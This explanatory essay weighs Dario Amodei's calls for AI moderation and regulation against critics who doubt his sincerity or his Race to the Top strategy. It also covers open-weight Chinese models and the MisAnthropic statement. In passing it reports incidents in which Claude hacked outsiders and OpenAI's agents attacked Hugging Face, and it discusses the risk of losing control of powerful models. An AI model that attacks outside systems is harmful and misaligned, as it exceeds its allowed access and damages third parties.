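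Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, distrusts Amodei's judgment of what is too dangerous to publish. He recalled in September that Amodei had called GPT-2, a model that is weak by today's standards, too dangerous to publish in 2019, and he thought everyone should make fun of Amodei for it. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full model for about nine months and published it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was wrong, but it did little harm because OpenAI could reverse its decision. A legal block would need to be equally easy to reverse, for example by expiring unless the agency renewed its finding of danger.

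The China problem is worst for open-weight models, because an American agency cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that anyone in America can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November and led open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If a law held back American open models of similar ability, companies that wanted open weights would use Moonshot's, and the dangerous capability would remain just as available.

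Moonshot did remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The company accepted a weaker product to limit misuse, which is slight evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will never hold back. This safeguard stays with the weights, unlike a filter on a company's own servers, but it left most of the hacking ability in place.

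A regulator could address the imbalance by judging a new model by how much danger it adds to what people can already download. An American developer could then publish a model no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the least careful developer in the world would in effect set the American standard. The regulator could also let developers publish weights some months after a closed release, so that software companies could first use the model to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. The delay would help against cyberattacks, but a few months is rarely long enough to prepare for a new biological weapon.

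## Calling for moderation while building superintelligence

Many critics find it hard to accept a call for restraint from someone who builds ever stronger AI models. Vilma Gryzinski, a columnist for the Brazilian newsmagazine Veja, made this complaint on 30 November in *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer “dominar o mundo”* (2026). The headline translates as "Dario Amodei favors moderating AI, but his crowd wants to 'dominate the world,'" and it doesn't attribute the quoted words to anyone. She adds in her summary line that superintelligence has reversed the situation, because humans now talk about creating a god and gaining unprecedented power.

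The column went online at 09:09 UTC (04:09 in New York), apparently hours before the November essay, so Gryzinski was probably responding to something Amodei had said earlier. Veja had reported Amodei's September call to slow down in Ferraz's *CEO da Anthropic pede que empresas desacelerem avanço da inteligência artificial* (2026). Ten days after that report, Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that the world should stop AI if it became dangerous, according to Souza's *O veredito de executivos da IA sobre seu perigo* (2026).

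A dispute from the week before the column fits her wording better. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over their own future. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, said nobody should be comfortable handing society over to AI. Both were indirectly criticizing a view they attributed to Anthropic.

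Amodei called the allegation absurd in a post on X, according to Estadão's *'Absurdo', diz CEO da Anthropic sobre entregar livre arbítrio para IA*. He wrote that humans should keep making political decisions through legitimate democratic processes, including decisions about how to treat AIs. He also said it might be wrong to leave some work to AI, such as having Claude build frontier models. Gryzinski was most likely criticizing this post in her column, though she may have meant the September essay. In either case, she was not judging the five principles, so her column is not evidence of how people received them.

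Critics often conflate three charges: that Amodei is insincere, that he is sincere but belongs to an industry whose aims would defeat moderation, and that he is sincere but his own strategy speeds up the race. A person could believe any one of these and reject the other two, and each has different consequences for his proposals.

### What the industry's leaders want

Some prominent people in AI talk the way Gryzinski describes. In 2023 Elon Musk said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had wanted to build what amounted to a digital god, though this is a rival's account of private conversations. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it), said in a talk quoted by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that AIs would eventually become more important than ordinary humans in almost every way. He thought this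 wasn't necessarily bad.

Altman was warning about AI while building it long before Amodei's essays. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but also that it had an obvious upside. By 2025 he described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else.

Amodei has criticized this kind of talk. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world, or to describe technological goals in religious terms. The same essay contains the closest thing in his writing to a plan for dominance, though by governments rather than Anthropic. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, and to offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated.

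Sutton's and Page's hopes do not show what Amodei hopes for. Gryzinski's charge is more convincing as a prediction that moderation will fail because the other people building AI don't want it. Altman and Brockman, who asked for limits on the day the November essay appeared, still consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The September plan depended heavily on the goodwill of these and other developers, which makes it fragile if they are determined to reach superintelligence.

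A law doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies it binds, so someone who thinks the industry's ambitions would defeat voluntary restraint has a reason to prefer the November proposals to the September ones. That objection would count against both sets of proposals only if the companies could also weaken the law or its enforcement, which is a reasonable worry given Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

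### Is Amodei sincere?

Amodei is unlikely to have invented the danger of AI to promote his products, because he was working on its risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, former employees told Nolan (2026) that he and six colleagues left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them added that personal conflict between Amodei and Altman played a part.

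It is harder to tell whether Amodei wants a slowdown enough to give anything up for it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf remarked that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #86* (2026) that the share sale raised more than $81 billion. Given its commitments, Anthropic will presumably spend much of that on computing power, which would help it build more capable models. Karpf's point is good evidence that Amodei is unwilling to fall behind, but much weaker evidence that he is faking his fears.

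Other critics cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She also thinks the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. This second criticism concerns Anthropic's priorities, so it could be right even if Amodei is sincere.

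Amodei answered the most detailed case against his company in October, in an exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin had listed nine things that sat badly with Anthropic's image:

- Four concerned the race itself: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks.
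- Two concerned its rules. Calvin cited the February change and a separate, weaker compliance framework that had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.
- Three concerned its dealings with Washington. Besides the leaked bill, Calvin cited a comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a letter to Congress. The letter blamed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders on a misconfiguration, not on misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked it back.

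Amodei called the first group ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and said Anthropic needed the flexibility the rule changes gave it. He conceded that the company could have handled the last three better. He also listed costly choices it had made, including strict biological safeguards that block some legitimate users, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon.

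Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Both lists are largely accurate, and they are compatible. Together they describe a company that will give up a good deal for safety as long as it can stay at the frontier. Whether that is admirable depends on whether staying there does more good than harm.

### The Race to the Top and its price

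In the November essay, Amodei claims that a carefully run Anthropic can make the whole industry less dangerous than it would be if the company did not exist. Anthropic can publish safety techniques for other companies to adopt, he argues, and its detailed analyses of risk can help society oversee the industry. He adds that competition for recruits pushes rivals to copy its good practices. He compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

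The clearest recent example is Altman's promise, on the day of the September essay, to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The evidence from hiring is less reliable. Mowshowitz likes the practice of asking recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, but he points out that candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The rival would then overestimate how much that safety practice matters to recruits.

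The theory has a drawback, which Amodei admits. A company in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running one race to superintelligence and another to better safety. He writes that Amodei concedes he is racing to superintelligence, but that goes further than what Amodei admits. Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Still, OpenAI and Google have to respond to a stronger Claude whatever Anthropic's reasons for building it.

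Invented numbers can illustrate when the bargain lowers the risk of disaster. Suppose the risk would be 20 percent without Anthropic, and that it rises by three percentage points for each year of preparation the world loses. Anthropic shortens that preparation by speeding up the field, but the example it sets then cuts the risk by some proportion.

| Anthropic's position | Preparation time lost | Cut in risk from its example | Chance of disaster |
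|---|---|---|---|
| It does not exist | None | None | 20.0% |
| It leads, with good practices | 1 year | One quarter | 17.3% |
| It is second, with good practices | 3 months | One fifth | 16.6% |
| It leads, with weak practices | 1 year | One twentieth | 21.9% |

With these numbers, Anthropic does good in the lead but slightly more in second place, where it gives up a little influence and regains nine months. If its practices are weak, the world would be safer without it, which is why Mowshowitz's low opinion of Anthropic's "top" matters so much to his argument. Nobody has measured how much the company's example reduces risk elsewhere or how much its progress speeds up its rivals, so the real values could favor either man.

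Amodei's own statements weaken the case for leading. In October he told Calvin that the forces behind the Race to the Top were "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, but several companies can be at the frontier at once. In a footnote to the November essay, he says the theory still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. The footnote contradicts the earlier comment about second place.

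Some safety researchers now think Anthropic does more harm than good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." This could be true even if Anthropic were the most careful developer. For example, if it had a 60 percent chance of being first to build a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance of then losing control of it, its chance of causing the catastrophe would be 6 percent. A more careless rival with a 20 percent chance of each would have a 4 percent chance.

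### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could lead to concentrated power and a loss of human control, "yet races to build it first." They accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation." They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

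More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of several PauseAI groups also signed. They want AI development to stop, while another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants it to go as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, signed as well. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signatories a "rare coalition."

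The range of signers is impressive evidence of distrust, but ambiguous wording made it easier to achieve. "Self-serving regulation" could mean overly strict rules that burden Anthropic's competitors or overly weak rules that spare Anthropic, so an accelerationist and a supporter of a pause can both sign with different meanings in mind. The organizers evidently mean weak rules, since they say the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The list of names is therefore weak evidence of what its signers would think of Amodei's five principles, which he published 12 days later.

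The organizers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and Mowshowitz reads its stock market filing the same way. Their complaint about weakened pledges is accurate too, though the word "quietly" is unfair because the policy change drew public criticism. Amodei disputes that Anthropic "races", and he announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait only after the statement came out.

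The signers also mix the charge of insincerity with one of self-deception. A company that uses safety as branding knows what it is doing. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the coalition recognizes the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." This second charge is more worrying for Anthropic's defenders because it is compatible with sincere belief, so proof that Amodei is honest would not answer it.

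Anthropic has defended itself in general terms. Ten days after the statement, Nolan quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company had tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to that vision. That restates the Race to the Top without addressing the specific charges. Anthropic had responded similarly in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives." It said it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

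### What would make the call credible

A company's conduct is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would act differently. Anthropic's delays and its willingness to admit evaluators meet this standard to some extent, but the most important promise in the November essay does not. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." He does not say what would convince him of this, so nobody outside the company could tell whether that point had been reached.

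The old Responsible Scaling Policy tried to settle in advance when Anthropic would slow development. Anthropic was still citing the policy for this purpose in September, but Calvin notes that the current version no longer commits the company to slow down or stop alone when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei says the company needs flexibility, which is reasonable for a firm whose rivals would overtake it during a pause, but this leaves the public with only his word that Anthropic would slow down when it should.

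Anthropic could restore part of the pledge it gave up without promising to stop alone in every case. It could publish the test results or incidents that would make it halt a training run, and let METR or another outside evaluator decide whether they had occurred. It could make part of the pledge conditional on rivals doing the same, which would also show whether they were willing. Amodei says his theory works from second place, so the most convincing act would be to let a competitor take the lead and not hurry to win it back, which an insincere company would be very reluctant to do.

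### Whether the proposals depend on Amodei

Distrust of Amodei can even be a reason to support his proposals, because the law would bind Anthropic too. If the company is as reckless as the MisAnthropic signers believe, that is a reason to put inspectors inside it and give the government power to block its models. Legislators who deeply distrust him could therefore vote for most of his principles, provided they wrote the details themselves.

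Amodei's November essay depends on his belief that careful developers can make the risks of AI "very small," and that the size of the danger depends on choices rather than a roll of "grim cosmic dice." Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but doubts that they will do the same for superintelligence.

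If Amodei is wrong about this, waiting 60 to 90 days between generations would only postpone the danger, even if he proposed it sincerely. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement instead. Legislators choosing between a waiting period and a ban would learn little from Amodei's character and would need evidence about whether safety methods that work on current models keep working on much stronger ones.
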